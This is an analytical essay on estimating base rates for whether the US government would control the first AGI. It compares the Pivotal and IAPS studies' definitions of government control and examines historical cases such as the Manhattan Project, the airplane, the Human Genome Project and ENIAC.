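# Base rates for whether the US government would control the first artificial general intelligence

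## The question and what a base rate can say about it

Private companies lead the work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Some forecasters expect a private company to build it. Others expect the US government to step in first and run the project itself or through contractors, as it did with the atomic bomb. One way to weigh these expectations is to count how often the US government controlled earlier technologies of comparable importance. This gives a base rate, which is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred, used as a starting probability for a new case.

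### Why the answer matters

Whoever controls the first AGI project decides whether a training run starts, when it stops, who may use the finished system and for what. Executives and a board make those decisions at a private company, but in a government project officials would make them, with final authority resting with the president and Congress.

Control of the first AGI project could matter more than the word "project" suggests. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* assumes that developers can make an AGI follow a set of written principles. The first project would then have to choose those principles. The obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to make the final decision when the text is unclear or someone wants to change it, so by default the board would have ultimate control over how the AGI behaves.

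The question also matters for a more practical reason, because safety plans depend on the kind of developer. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposed an oversight board with legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models, and emergency channels for technical staff to warn the executive branch. Those measures suit a government project but would need a good deal of reworking for a company that answers to investors. Hastings-Woodhouse took no position on whether a government project is likely, and argued that plausibility is enough to justify the planning. That is fair for a single paper, but people dividing limited time between plans for a government project and a private one need at least a rough probability.

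### Where the question came from

According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley's AI scene had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) before the idea reached a wider public in June 2024. That month Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In one chapter, *IV. The Project* (2024), he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

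Aschenbrenner called his main claim descriptive, meaning that he thought the government would take charge whether or not anyone liked it. He expected officials to move late and then all at once, as they did in March 2020, when Covid, which many people had dismissed, led within weeks to a national shutdown and trillions of dollars of spending. He had in mind something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between cloud providers, AI labs and the government. He did not think the project would require literal nationalization, the transfer of a private company, or of its project, into government ownership and operation. He also thought the government should be in charge, because he compared superintelligence to a nuclear arsenal and did not want a chief executive to command one.

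The period the prediction covers has not ended. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) found that, as of May 2026, the leading labs had not merged and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts, for any such project.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, and listed this first among its key recommendations. All 12 members of the commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of economic ties with China, voted for the report. Despite the name, the specific measures were money and priority for private industry. Congress would give the executive branch broad multiyear authority to sign contracts with AI, cloud and data center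 companies, and the secretary of defense would give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which moves a program's orders to the front of the line at its suppliers. The terms of the contracts would determine whether such a program put the government in control or only made it a very large customer.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario about a leading American company, "OpenBrain," whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In February 2027 someone in the cabinet raises nationalization, advisers from the tech industry warn the president that it would ruin the company producing the advances, and the president settles for stricter security terms in OpenBrain's Defense Department contract. The new terms come too late to stop Chinese spies from stealing one of OpenBrain's models that same month. By August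 the White House has a contingency plan to seize rival companies' data centers and hand them to OpenBrain. In the scenario's "slowdown" ending, the government combines the country's leading AI projects, and company leaders and officials share power over the resulting superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, with median estimates somewhat later.

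### Base rates and reference classes

Scenarios like these are hard to check in advance. Each step can sound plausible even when the whole chain is unlikely, and readers may overestimate how likely a vivid story is. To estimate a base rate, we set the story aside at first and count how often similar events have happened.

Suppose a commuter wants to know whether tomorrow's 7:40 train will be late. It was late on 10 of the last 50 weekdays, so the base rate is 20%. But heavy snow is forecast, and the train was late on three of the four snowy mornings in that period. Both rates are correct, but they use different reference classes, the sets of past cases chosen as comparable to the new one. The snowy mornings are more like tomorrow, but there were so few that one more, with the train on time, would have lowered the rate from 75% to 60%.

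The same difficulty is much worse for AGI. Few technologies are of comparable importance, they arose in very different circumstances, and none is a close match. Any base rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference class, and much of the argument about government control is about that choice. Aschenbrenner wrote that AGI would belong in a category "more like nukes than the internet." Anyone who accepts that has nearly accepted that the government would control AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse described private AI development as a departure from the pattern of nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, but three examples can be chosen to fit almost any pattern. Someone who counts cases must at least say in advance which ones belong on the list, and include those that point the other way.

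Even a carefully counted base rate is only a starting point. It leaves out who is ahead in AI now, how the present administration regards the technology companies, and what China is doing. A forecaster has to adjust for those facts afterward and should be able to explain how far each one moves the estimate and why.

### The two studies

Most of the counts come from two pieces of research. A research fellow wrote the earlier one, *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?* (2024), during the Pivotal Research Fellowship and posted it on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. It calculates what share of a list of important innovations, beginning with the automobile of 1886, the US government controlled. It then considers four reasons to adjust that share: possible declines over time in government control and in the US share of the world's research spending,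 the difference between war and peace, and the difference between expensive and cheap projects. It presents the results as exploratory guesses for other researchers to build on.

The later and larger study is Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They gathered six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy for a three-hour online workshop, showed them counts of past technologies in five reference classes, let them argue, and collected their probabilities before and after. They wanted explicit probabilities because policy researchers were already choosing their work based on unstated assumptions about whether there would be a government project, and numbers would let them choose more deliberately. They also worried that if prominent people overconfidently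 predicted an American government project, other countries might start their own, which could help bring about an arms race.

The Pivotal and IAPS studies are not independent. The Pivotal study took its cases from Anderson-Samways's unpublished 2023 work, and Delaney commented on drafts of the study. Similar figures from the two studies would therefore be weaker confirmation than similar figures from two teams that had built their lists of cases independently.

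They also set different thresholds for the technology itself. The Pivotal author did not think the exact definition of AGI mattered much, but pointed to one from the forecasting site Metaculus. It requires a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, score highly on a broad set of exam questions, solve interview-level programming problems, and direct a robot to assemble a scale model of a Ferrari.

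The IAPS study's threshold is AIR-10, an AI system that makes leading AI research teams' progress on algorithms ten times as fast. It does not require robotics. In a test for AIR-10, some randomly assigned research teams would work for ten weeks without any AI from after 2022, others would work for one week with the new system, and judges who did not know which teams had the system would compare the results. Anderson-Samways and Delaney acknowledged that nobody may ever run that experiment, in which case a panel of experts would have to decide. They preferred AIR-10 because they found the other definitions too vague to forecast, too weak to guarantee a transformative system, or limited to one kind of effect, such as the military one.

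The answer can depend on the threshold chosen. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's research reaches ten times its normal speed in June 2027, and the company announces AGI in July. It is still private in both months, though it has a demanding Defense Department contract. The government gets a formal share of control only in October, when a joint committee of company and government representatives begins to oversee a stronger system. In this scenario, a private company builds the first AIR-10, but the government shares control of the first superintelligence.

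The word "first" also matters. Aschenbrenner predicted that a government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He could be right about that even if a private company reached AGI before the project did, and then the government would not have controlled the first AGI.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether "the government" will control AGI may have any of these in mind:

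- Will the US government control the first AGI?
- Will any government control it?
- Will the US government control it, given that the first AGI is built in the United States?

The version about any government has the highest probability of the first two, since it also counts a Chinese state project, for example. The version with the condition sets aside every future in which another country gets there first. A simple identity links it to the unconditional question about the US government:

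P(US government controls it) = P(first built in the US) × P(government control, given built in the US)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that the first AGI is built in the United States, and a 50% chance that the US government controls it if it is built there. Then the chance that the US government controls the first AGI is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 30%. Suppose also that if the first AGI is built elsewhere, there is a 75% chance that some government controls it. This adds 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, so the chance that any government controls the first AGI is 60%. A person with one consistent set of beliefs could therefore truthfully answer 30%, 50% or 60%, depending on the question, and two people who quote different figures may not disagree.

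The identity omits the case where the US government leads a project located abroad, perhaps in an allied country with spare electricity. To include it, the right-hand side needs a second term, the chance that the first AGI is built outside the United States times the chance that the US government controls it anyway. If that second chance were 5% in the example above, the term would add 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 and raise the answer from 30% to 32%. The size of this term depends on what "built in the US" means. Anderson-Samways and Delaney counted a system as American if its main decision-makers were US persons or companies, or if a US entity owned the intellectual property, even with every data center overseas. On that definition the term is close to zero, because a project that the US government directs has American decision-makers wherever its computers are.

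The IAPS workshop asked the conditional question, telling participants to imagine that AIR-10 had first been developed in the United States by the end of 2035. The Pivotal study addressed the unconditional question. This difference affects how foreign inventions are treated. The automobile, for example, was invented abroad, so it counts in the Pivotal study as a case that the US government did not control, which lowers the rate. Anderson-Samways and Delaney removed it from their list, along with the steam engine and other technologies developed outside the United States.

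A rate from the Pivotal study therefore already reflects that other countries invented some of these things. A rate from the IAPS study has to be multiplied by the chance that the United States builds AGI first before it can be compared with a Pivotal rate. This difference also explains why the Pivotal study examines the American share of world research spending, which bears directly on where the first AGI is built but much less on who would control it if it were built in the United States.

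## What counts as government control

The Pivotal and IAPS studies use different rules for what counts as government control, so some arrangements count in only one of the studies. Even under a single rule, several historical cases can be classified either way, depending on which point in the technology's history the coder looks at.

### The half-of-decisions rule

The Pivotal paper *Will the US Government Control the First AGI* counts the US government as controlling a technology if it can make at least 50% of the important decisions about its development and deployment. For AGI, the relevant decisions are those "immediately preceding the first successful AGI development and deployment."

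A joint project with a private firm or another country counts as government control as long as the government holds at least half of the decision-making power. The government does not need to be the sole owner of the intellectual property, which matters because contractors often keep rights to what they develop with government money. Ordinary regulation does not count, and the author wrote in 2024 that the regulatory power the US government then had over AI did not meet this definition.

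This definition is rough, as the author says, because some decisions matter more than others. A company makes thousands of choices about data and settings when it trains a model, but the single decision to release it may matter more than all of them. Applying the definition therefore requires judging which decisions are important and how much weight to give each one.

It is also unclear whether the government needs to make half of each kind of decision or half of the total. Suppose officials make five of the 20 important decisions about development and 18 of the 20 about deployment. The project counts as government-controlled if the coder pools the two kinds, because officials made 23 of the 40 decisions (58%), but not if the coder treats them separately, because officials made only a quarter of the development decisions.

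Because the threshold is "at least" half of the power, a company and the government that split power equally in a joint venture would both count as controlling it. A partner with half the votes can block a decision but cannot force one through, so a project could count as government-controlled even if officials could not pass any decision without the company's consent.

### The build-and-acquire rule

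Anderson-Samways and Delaney set two conditions in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. A project is government-led only if the US government does both of these things:

- It decides whether and when to start and stop developing the AI model.
- It acquires the final model, and so decides how to deploy it, or whether to deploy it at all.

They wanted both because a dangerous system could do harm during development as well as after its release.

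The government meets the start-stop condition if it has official authority over when training starts and stops, even if a private company does all of the training. Officials do not have to choose datasets or supervise the daily work. "The government" here means Congress, the president, and any federal agency or group of agencies, including agencies that do not exist yet.

Under the acquisition condition, a company may keep a copy of the model, but the government must be able to use its own copy as it sees fit. Power to regulate how the company uses its copy is not enough. If the finished system combines several pieces of software, only the most important piece counts. At present that is the foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which developers build the rest, so a government model with a private firm's code-checking tool attached still counts as a government model.

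In the IAPS study, a project runs from the start of the training run, through any later improvements, until the system reaches AIR-10, the study's threshold of a tenfold speedup in AI research. A government has not led the project if it buys or seizes the first such system after a company has finished it, or if it builds a later, more powerful one.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney acknowledged that the build-and-acquire rule leaves out an important case, in which the government acquires a system that already exists. Three workshop participants thought this was more likely, once officials had realized the system's strategic importance. A "no" under the rule therefore includes futures in which the government acquires the system later. Forecasting who will have AGI a year after its creation requires a different question.

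A government-led project can take any of five forms:

- **Consortium:** the government coordinates two or more laboratories, public or private, in one project.
- **Government laboratory:** the whole project takes place in a single government laboratory.
- **Nationalization:** a single private laboratory starts the project and a single government laboratory finishes it.
- **Private contractor:** a single private laboratory does the work under a contract that it accepted voluntarily.
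- **Legal compulsion:** a single private laboratory does the work because the government used its legal powers to make it do so.

A laboratory counts as a government laboratory if an agency owns most of it or if officials hold a majority in its management or on its board. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory qualifies because the Department of Energy owns it, although a private partner runs it. A company counts as a voluntary contractor even if it signs a contract under pressure from officials, or if it signs willingly and the president later uses the Defense Production Act to move the government's order ahead of other work. The project counts as legal compulsion only if the government forces the company to accept the contract.

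How a government takeover of a company is classified depends on when it happens. If the takeover comes before the final project begins, and that project then succeeds, the result is classified as "government laboratory." A takeover during the project counts as nationalization, even if the government takes only the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). A takeover after the system is complete does not count.

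A project of any form must meet both conditions. An agency that buys a finished commercial model fails the start-stop condition, however much it paid, because it had no say over the training.

### Two near misses

Anderson-Samways and Delaney illustrate the rule with two hypothetical arrangements that nearly satisfy it. In one, the White House receives a daily report on a leading company's training run, and the president can stop the run over safety or security concerns. The president never steps in, and the company finishes its model and deploys it freely. This does not count as government control because the government never acquires the model, and the president's power to stop the training run does not include deciding what to do with the finished model.

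In the other arrangement, the government has no part in the training. A law requires any company that trains a model with certain characteristics, such as military importance, to share a copy with the government. Officials then have the model, but the company alone decided whether and when to train it, so the start-stop condition is not met.

If the daily reports and the copy-sharing law applied to the same model, the project could count as government-controlled. The president would have official authority over the training run and would not need to exercise it. The government would also get a copy to deploy under the law.

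Anderson-Samways and Delaney say only that a combination "could" meet the definition, and whether it did would depend on the details. In their example, the president can stop a training run, though the condition also covers starting one. In practice the two powers overlap, because a company gains little by starting a run that the president will soon halt. But if the law allowed a halt only for a serious security failure, and the company otherwise chose when to train, it would be hard to argue that the government was deciding. The government would also have to be free to use its copy of the model. A law that let officials inspect the model for dangerous abilities, but not use it, would not meet the acquisition condition.

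Under the combined arrangement, a project might count as government-led even if the company raised its own money, chose its own research and sold its own copy to the public. Such a project would probably fail the half-of-decisions rule, because the company would make nearly all the other important decisions.

A project can also pass the half-of-decisions rule but fail the build-and-acquire rule. This would happen if the government had half the votes in a joint venture, but the company owned the finished model and officials needed its agreement to use it. Neither rule is a stricter version of the other, so subtracting a fixed amount from a rate based on one does not give the rate based on the other.

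### Which stage of a technology counts

Both rules have to be applied at a particular stage in a technology's history, and there are many to choose from. The Pivotal study lists this problem among its limitations. Scientists often make the main breakthrough before anyone fully deploys the technology, and the first deployment often comes before engineers have solved the problems of using it at scale. The study's codes do not consistently refer to the same stage.

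The airplane, for example, gets a 0, for no US government control, because the study counts the Wright brothers as the airplane's inventors and they had no government affiliation at the time. One commenter on the study objected that government control of aircraft has historically been very high, noting that Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the US government during the Second World War.

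Both descriptions are accurate for their own period. The Wright brothers look like the natural comparison for who will control the *first* AGI, because the first airplane flew about four decades before the wartime aircraft projects. Those later projects might well pass the build-and-acquire rule, since the government could order a new bomber, cancel it, or take delivery of the finished aircraft.

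The Wright brothers' airplane is an imperfect comparison because it could barely fly, and it took years of work and many factories before aircraft could decide battles. A company that finishes an AGI can immediately copy it onto as many computers as it can get. The first AGI might therefore be as strategically important as a wartime air fleet on the day it is finished, which would give a government reasons to want it that no government had for wanting the first airplane.

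The Human Genome Project, which produced the first sequence of human DNA between 1990 and 2003, is harder to classify. The critic objected that the study also gives the decoding of the human genome a 0, although the US government started and directed the project and provided most of its funding.

There is good evidence that the United States initiated the Human Genome Project. According to Wang, Xia and colleagues (2017), in *The international Human Genome Project (HGP) and China's contribution*, the United States started it in October 1990, and Britain, France, Germany and Japan joined only in 1996. Birney (2021), in *The International Human Genome Project*, instead describes the project as international in conception as well as execution, for both practical and principled reasons. Even in that account, American agencies were involved from the beginning.

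The funding is less clear. *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the National Human Genome Research Institute, puts the total cost at roughly $3 billion and notes that the mix of international funders made precise accounting difficult. The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for the American researchers. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reports that the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together funded 90% of the human sequencing. This combined figure does not show whether the NIH paid for most of it.

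As for direction, Maxson Jones and colleagues describe heavy-handed control by the NIH, the Department of Energy and later the Wellcome Trust, especially through five-year plans. The NIH and the trust were also influential enough to get the consortium to require its laboratories to put new human DNA sequences online every day, though the idea came from two scientists who had worked on a worm genome. Germany, Japan and France had to make exceptions to their own policies to stay in, and China could join in 1999 only by accepting the rule. Yet some laboratory heads never even tried to release data daily, so the funders had less authority over the laboratories in practice than they had formally.

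Under the half-of-decisions rule, the result depends on how a coder divides power between the American agencies and the Wellcome Trust. The build-and-acquire rule is stranger to apply, because the US government acquired the sequence and could use it as it pleased, but the sequence was also freely available online to everyone else. The obstacle is the start-stop condition. The government could have stopped funding American laboratories, but it could not have ordered a British charity to stop. Anderson-Samways and Delaney did not have to settle the matter because they excluded the Human Genome Project from their list for not being solely American.

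Who sequenced the human genome first also depends on which stage a coder picks. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a private company, later named Celera Genomics, would race the public project. The two sides agreed to a tie in 2000 and published separate drafts in 2001. The public consortium's draft covered 90% of the genome and, according to NHGRI, had more than 150,000 gaps. By April 2003 the consortium had a version with fewer than 400. A coder who picks the draft stage has both a public and a private winner, but one who picks the 2003 version can credit the consortium alone.

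These disputes can change the base rate. On a list of 27.5 technologies, changing one full case from 0 to 1 raises the rate by 3.6 percentage points, so it would rise by about seven points if the critic were right about both the airplane and the genome.

### The neural network objection

The critic applied the same argument to AI. If the Wright brothers' work determines how the airplane is classified, then AI should be classified by the work of Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts and Frank Rosenblatt, who developed the first artificial neural networks in the 1940s and 1950s. The critic said they worked with minimal government involvement, so AI would already count as private whatever happens from now on. The critic considered this result absurd and took it as proof that the method is wrong.

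The critic's history is partly mistaken. Cornell University's *Final Summary Report on Contract Nonr 401-40*, which Rosenblatt wrote in 1971, records that the Office of Naval Research had been the main supporter of his research program since the program began in 1959, with some help from other federal agencies. The work included theorems about perceptrons (Rosenblatt's early neural networks), computer simulations, and a large machine for recognizing speech. But funding a university program does not amount to controlling it, and the objection does not depend on this example. McCulloch and Pitts contributed a theoretical paper, and once it was published there was little left for anyone to control.

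The Pivotal author replied that nobody knows what the crucial step toward AGI will be. It could be a breakthrough in basic science, a massive increase in scale, or a new combination of existing technologies. It is also unclear how the stages of an older technology would correspond to those of AGI. Given this uncertainty, the author thought it reasonable to mix early and late stages in the list, choosing a cutoff for each technology that seemed to make sense. The author agreed that a better study would measure government control at every stage and weight the stages by their likely importance for AGI, but did not have time to do this.

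Wartime production is not the only reasonable stage at which to judge government control. If AGI came from a sudden discovery in a small laboratory, the Wright brothers' invention of the airplane would be a better guide than Boeing's wartime production.

The appeal to uncertainty only partly justifies mixing stages, though. We may not know which technical step will lead to AGI, but the half-of-decisions rule already tells us to check who is in charge just before the first successful development and deployment. Coders could check each older case at the matching moment, when someone first had a version that worked. That would still select the Wright brothers for the airplane, but it would rule out the neural networks of the 1950s for AI, because a perceptron is not an AGI. This would have answered the critic directly and been a stronger reply than the appeal to uncertainty.

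The Pivotal study already fixes a stage for other purposes. In sorting technologies by cost, it counted only the spending of whoever brought the innovation to "its final completed form". It used the same cutoff to separate government staff from contractors, so it counted the Manhattan Project's workers as government employees and the university team behind ENIAC, an early computer, as academics on a military contract. Using this cutoff for the control codes as well would have made them easier to compare.

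Coding technologies at a mixture of stages also gives a sound average only if the choices do not favor early or late stages. Coders who usually look for a named inventor will tend to pick early stages. They will find too little government control if governments tend to get involved late, as they did with aircraft, and too much if governments tend to fund early work that companies later take over. A longer list coded in the same way will have the same bias.

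The weighting that the author suggested would at least bring these choices into the open. Take the airplane, and suppose government control was 0 at the invention and 1 in wartime production. If a coder gives the invention a weight of *w* and production the remaining 1 − *w*, then:

Government control = (*w* × 0) + ((1 − *w*) × 1) = 1 − *w*

The airplane's code depends on how much weight the invention gets relative to the war. Giving the invention 80% of the weight produces a code of 0.2, and giving it 30% produces 0.7. The study's code of 0 puts all the weight on the invention and the critic's objection puts nearly all of it on the war, but few people would defend either extreme as a guide to AGI.

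### Fractional codes for shared projects

The Pivotal study uses fractions for a different purpose. Most technologies get a 0 or a 1. The laser, from 1960, gets a 0, and the first synthetic virus, a poliovirus that scientists made in 2002, gets a 1. The digital electronic computer, which the study dates to 1943, gets 0.33 because several parties developed it under different arrangements. Dividing the case equally among three developers, one of them under US government control, would be one way to get that figure.

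Anderson-Samways's original data counted control by the US government or an allied government, while the Pivotal study counted only control by the US government. A project that the British government ran alone would therefore score 1 in the original data and 0 in the Pivotal study.

Fractions let the coder split credit when a case had several winners. The human genome seems to fit a fraction better than a 0. Suppose, for illustration, that American agencies deserve half the credit for the public consortium's work. If the coder picks the draft genome and splits credit for it evenly between the consortium and Celera, the US government's share is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the coder picks the 2003 version, which the consortium finished alone, the share is 0.5.

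But fractional codes don't fit a threshold rule well. If control means making at least half of the important decisions, a government with a third of the power should get a 0. A code of 0.33 must measure something else, perhaps the share of a technology's development that took place under government control.

The choice between adding fractions and applying a threshold changes the base rate. If the government had a one-third share in each of three technologies, adding the fractions would give one controlled technology out of three, or 33%, while applying the threshold would give none. If each share were 60%, adding would give 60% and the threshold would give 100%. Whether the government will control the first AGI is a yes-or-no question, and an average of shares is not quite the probability of a yes.

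A fractional value for government control makes sense as a probability only when it is unclear which project came first. For example, people still argue about which machine was the first computer. If three machines have equally good claims and the US government controlled one of them, 0.33 is a sensible probability that the government controlled the first. The same reasoning would apply to AGI if several laboratories reached it within weeks of each other, but not to a single joint project in which the government had a third of the votes.

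Anderson-Samways and Delaney considered treating government leadership as a matter of degree, but decided that this would make it difficult to collect numerical forecasts. They used a yes-or-no rule instead, which leaves out some detail. For example, a company whose training runs the president can halt at any time counts as a "no", as does a company that has never spoken to an official.

### Both rules applied to AGI

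The table applies the rules to four invented arrangements. In each, an American company builds the first AGI, and the system is also capable enough to qualify as AIR-10.

| Arrangement | Half-of-decisions rule | Build-and-acquire rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Minority shareholding.** The government owns 10% of the company and fills one of nine board seats. It has no other special rights. | Fails. One vote in nine is far short of half. | Fails both conditions. The government cannot start or stop training, and owning shares does not give it the model. |
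| **Exclusive contract.** The company builds the system for the Defense Department alone. Officials decide when training starts and stops, and they receive the model to use as they wish. | Probably passes. Officials make the largest decisions, but a coder who counts many of the company's technical choices as important could disagree. | Passes, as a private contractor project. |
| **Licensing regime.** The company needs a federal license for each large training run, and the regulator can withdraw it at any time. The company keeps the model and sells access to it. | Fails. The government can forbid the project, but the company makes most of the decisions within it. | Fails the acquisition condition. The license may satisfy the start-stop condition. |
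| **Seizure after completion.** The company finishes the system on its own. A week later, before any release, the government takes the model and bars the company from using it. | Unclear. The government makes every deployment decision and no development decision, so the result depends on whether the coder pools them. | Fails the start-stop condition, because the government arrived after development had ended. |

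## Technologies the government built or commissioned

The exclusive contract in the table has precedents. During the Second World War and the Cold War, the US military paid companies and universities to build the atomic bomb, ENIAC (an early electronic computer) and the ARPANET (the computer network from which the Internet grew). All three projects pass both tests of government control, though ENIAC is open to some argument. The government still controls the American bomb, but it lost control of electronic computing almost as soon as the first machine worked, and it deliberately handed the Internet's main network to private companies.

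### The atomic bomb

Scientists outside the government had the idea for the atomic bomb. In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. Physicists soon saw that each split might release neutrons that caused further splits, and that this chain reaction could power an enormous bomb. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), an official Department of Energy history, describes how the Hungarian refugee physicist Leo Szilard helped Albert Einstein draft a letter urging President Roosevelt to support the research, because Germany already seemed to be supporting it. Roosevelt learned of the letter in October 1939 and appointed a committee to study uranium.

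The government took charge of atomic bomb research slowly. Its first payment, in February 1940, was $6,000. In 1939 and 1940, academic scientists did most of the work in university laboratories, and private foundations provided most of the money. Officials became much more interested in July 1941, when a British committee reported that ten kilograms of purified uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb and that one could be ready in about two years. That October, Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost. Bush needed the president's permission to go on to production.

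From then on the president decided whether the project went ahead. The Army joined in 1942, set up the Manhattan Engineer District to run the work, and in September put Leslie Groves, the engineer overseeing the Pentagon's construction, in command. In December Roosevelt approved about $500 million for full-scale factories. Gosling argues that the project grew through a series of commitments, each following from earlier and smaller ones, rather than from a single decision.

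Whether a coder records government control therefore depends on the date, though less than it does for the airplane. In early 1940, nuclear fission research was still mostly private and academic. By December 1942, when Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, the government was paying for the experiment and the Army commanded the whole effort. A coder would record government control for both the first working reactor and the first working bomb.

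The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, many of them through private companies. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the engineering firm Stone & Webster designed and built a plant that enriched uranium by electromagnetic separation, and Tennessee Eastman operated it. Westinghouse, General Electric and Allis-Chalmers supplied equipment. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at the University of California had developed the process and kept sending improvements while the builders poured the foundations.

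The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014) describes these companies as often joining "kicking and screaming." The chemical company DuPont told Groves that it might be able to mass-produce plutonium, the other potential bomb material, by 1945, but that the chances were low. DuPont was also sensitive about its reputation because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. It finally agreed to work for one dollar more than its costs, promised to leave the bomb business after the war, and offered all its patents to the government.

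DuPont still had a lot of power inside the project. It insisted on full control of the plutonium work at Oak Ridge, and Groves agreed. One of its managers, Crawford Greenewalt, chose the cooling method for the full-scale reactors and the chemical process for extracting the plutonium. The Chicago scientists, who had invented most of the technology, complained that their laboratory was turning into a DuPont subsidiary.

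Officials made the biggest decisions, although a coder who simply counted technical choices might credit the contractors with more than half of them. In November 1942 a committee with one member each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office canceled the centrifuge, one of four competing ways to make bomb material. In December 1943 Groves shut down the first production unit at the electromagnetic plant because its magnets kept shorting out. Scientists advised on how to use the bomb against Japan, but the order to the bomber crews came from the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff. After the second attack, President Truman held back a third.

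Government control of the Manhattan Project meant control by the president and a handful of senior officials, with little of the congressional oversight that people might now expect of a public project. Secrecy let Groves and his superiors ignore most of the politics that would surround a peacetime program, and Groves knew he would have money for as long as the White House supported him.

The bomb cost nearly $2 billion, or about 0.3% of US gross domestic product (GDP) from 1943 to 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, while Gosling gives roughly $2.2 billion. Most of the money in the Brookings breakdown went into factories, with 63% going to Oak Ridge and 21% to the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4%, and about the same amount went to research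 and development.

The United States could afford to build the atomic bomb during the war. By August 1945 it had spent about $20 billion on the bomb, in 1996 dollars, compared with $64 billion on tanks. A private company would have found the same spending much harder to justify, because the bomb was unproven and could legally be sold to only one customer.

The US government kept control of nuclear technology after the war. The Manhattan Engineer District ran the nuclear program until January 1947, when a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over. Congress had argued bitterly over whether officers or civilians should be in charge, and many of the project's scientists had campaigned against continued military control, but both sides' bills kept the technology in government hands. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, gave the commission the monopoly on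 atomic research and development that the Army had held during the war.

Congress loosened the monopoly nine years after World War II with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allowed private companies to build and own nuclear reactors under federal license. The government has kept control of American nuclear weapons for more than 80 years. It also kept much of the land, including property at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos that the Department of Energy still owns and manages.

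The US government kept American companies out of the weapons business for far longer than it kept its main rival, the Soviet Union, from building a bomb. Soviet intelligence had been receiving information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, and other agents since 1942, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The bomb passes the half-of-decisions rule if the coder gives the choices to build and drop it more weight than the choice of a cooling system. It easily passes the build-and-acquire rule, because officials decided when the work started and which parts of it stopped, and only the government acquired the result. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* cites the Manhattan Project as an example of a consortium because the government coordinated many laboratories in one program.

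### ENIAC

The Army wanted a faster way to calculate firing tables, which told gunners how to aim. Each combination of weapon and ammunition needed its own table, and each table required calculating many trajectories. A skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to work out a 60-second trajectory. The best mechanical analyzer took 15 minutes, and ENIAC would take 30 seconds.

John Mauchly, an instructor at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering, suggested an all-electronic machine in 1942. He had been interested in the problem for years, partly because he wanted to process large amounts of weather data. According to *Reckoners*, he had already built a few test circuits at a small Pennsylvania college, and he pushed harder after meeting John Atanasoff in 1940, who was working on his own electronic computer. The Army therefore had to recognize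 a good proposal, rather than come up with the idea itself, and the proposal came from a university that was already doing calculations for the Army.

Herman Goldstine, an Army officer and mathematician, was supervising those calculations at the Moore School. Early in 1943 he asked Mauchly and a young engineer, J. Presper Eckert, to write an outline of their machine. Goldstine and a professor at the school took the outline to Colonel Paul Gillon, who ran research for the Army's Ordnance Department. Weik (1961) reports in *The ENIAC Story* that Gillon expected "formidable opposition" because the machine might well not work, but obtained permission anyway and accepted responsibility for the project.

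The first contract, dated June 5, 1943, committed $61,700 to six months of research and a report. Nine supplements extended the work to 1946, raised the total to $486,804.22, and required the university to deliver a working machine. Because each supplement extended the work only briefly, the Army could have stopped funding the project simply by declining to sign the next one, and the university had no other obvious source for that much money.

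University staff designed and built ENIAC, with Eckert as chief engineer and Mauchly as principal consultant. Goldstine stayed on as the Army's resident supervisor and contributed to the mathematics. The main accounts of his role come from the Army, which has an interest in receiving credit. According to a later Army Research Laboratory history, its author contacted the organizers of an anniversary celebration to make sure they did not overlook the Army.

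In at least one case, an officer overruled the engineers. The U.S. Army Ordnance Corps' *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961) describes a proposal to store numbers in tubes of mercury, which promised much more memory. The officer, Gillon, insisted on a proven design with less memory because he wanted a working machine soon. He then obtained a separate contract for a second computer, EDVAC, that would use the mercury memory.

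ENIAC was finished too late for use in the war. The Moore School finished assembling it in the fall of 1945 and dedicated it in February 1946, and the Army accepted it that July. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia, the Army moved the machine from the university to its Ballistic Research Laboratory in Maryland in 1947, as the original contract provided.

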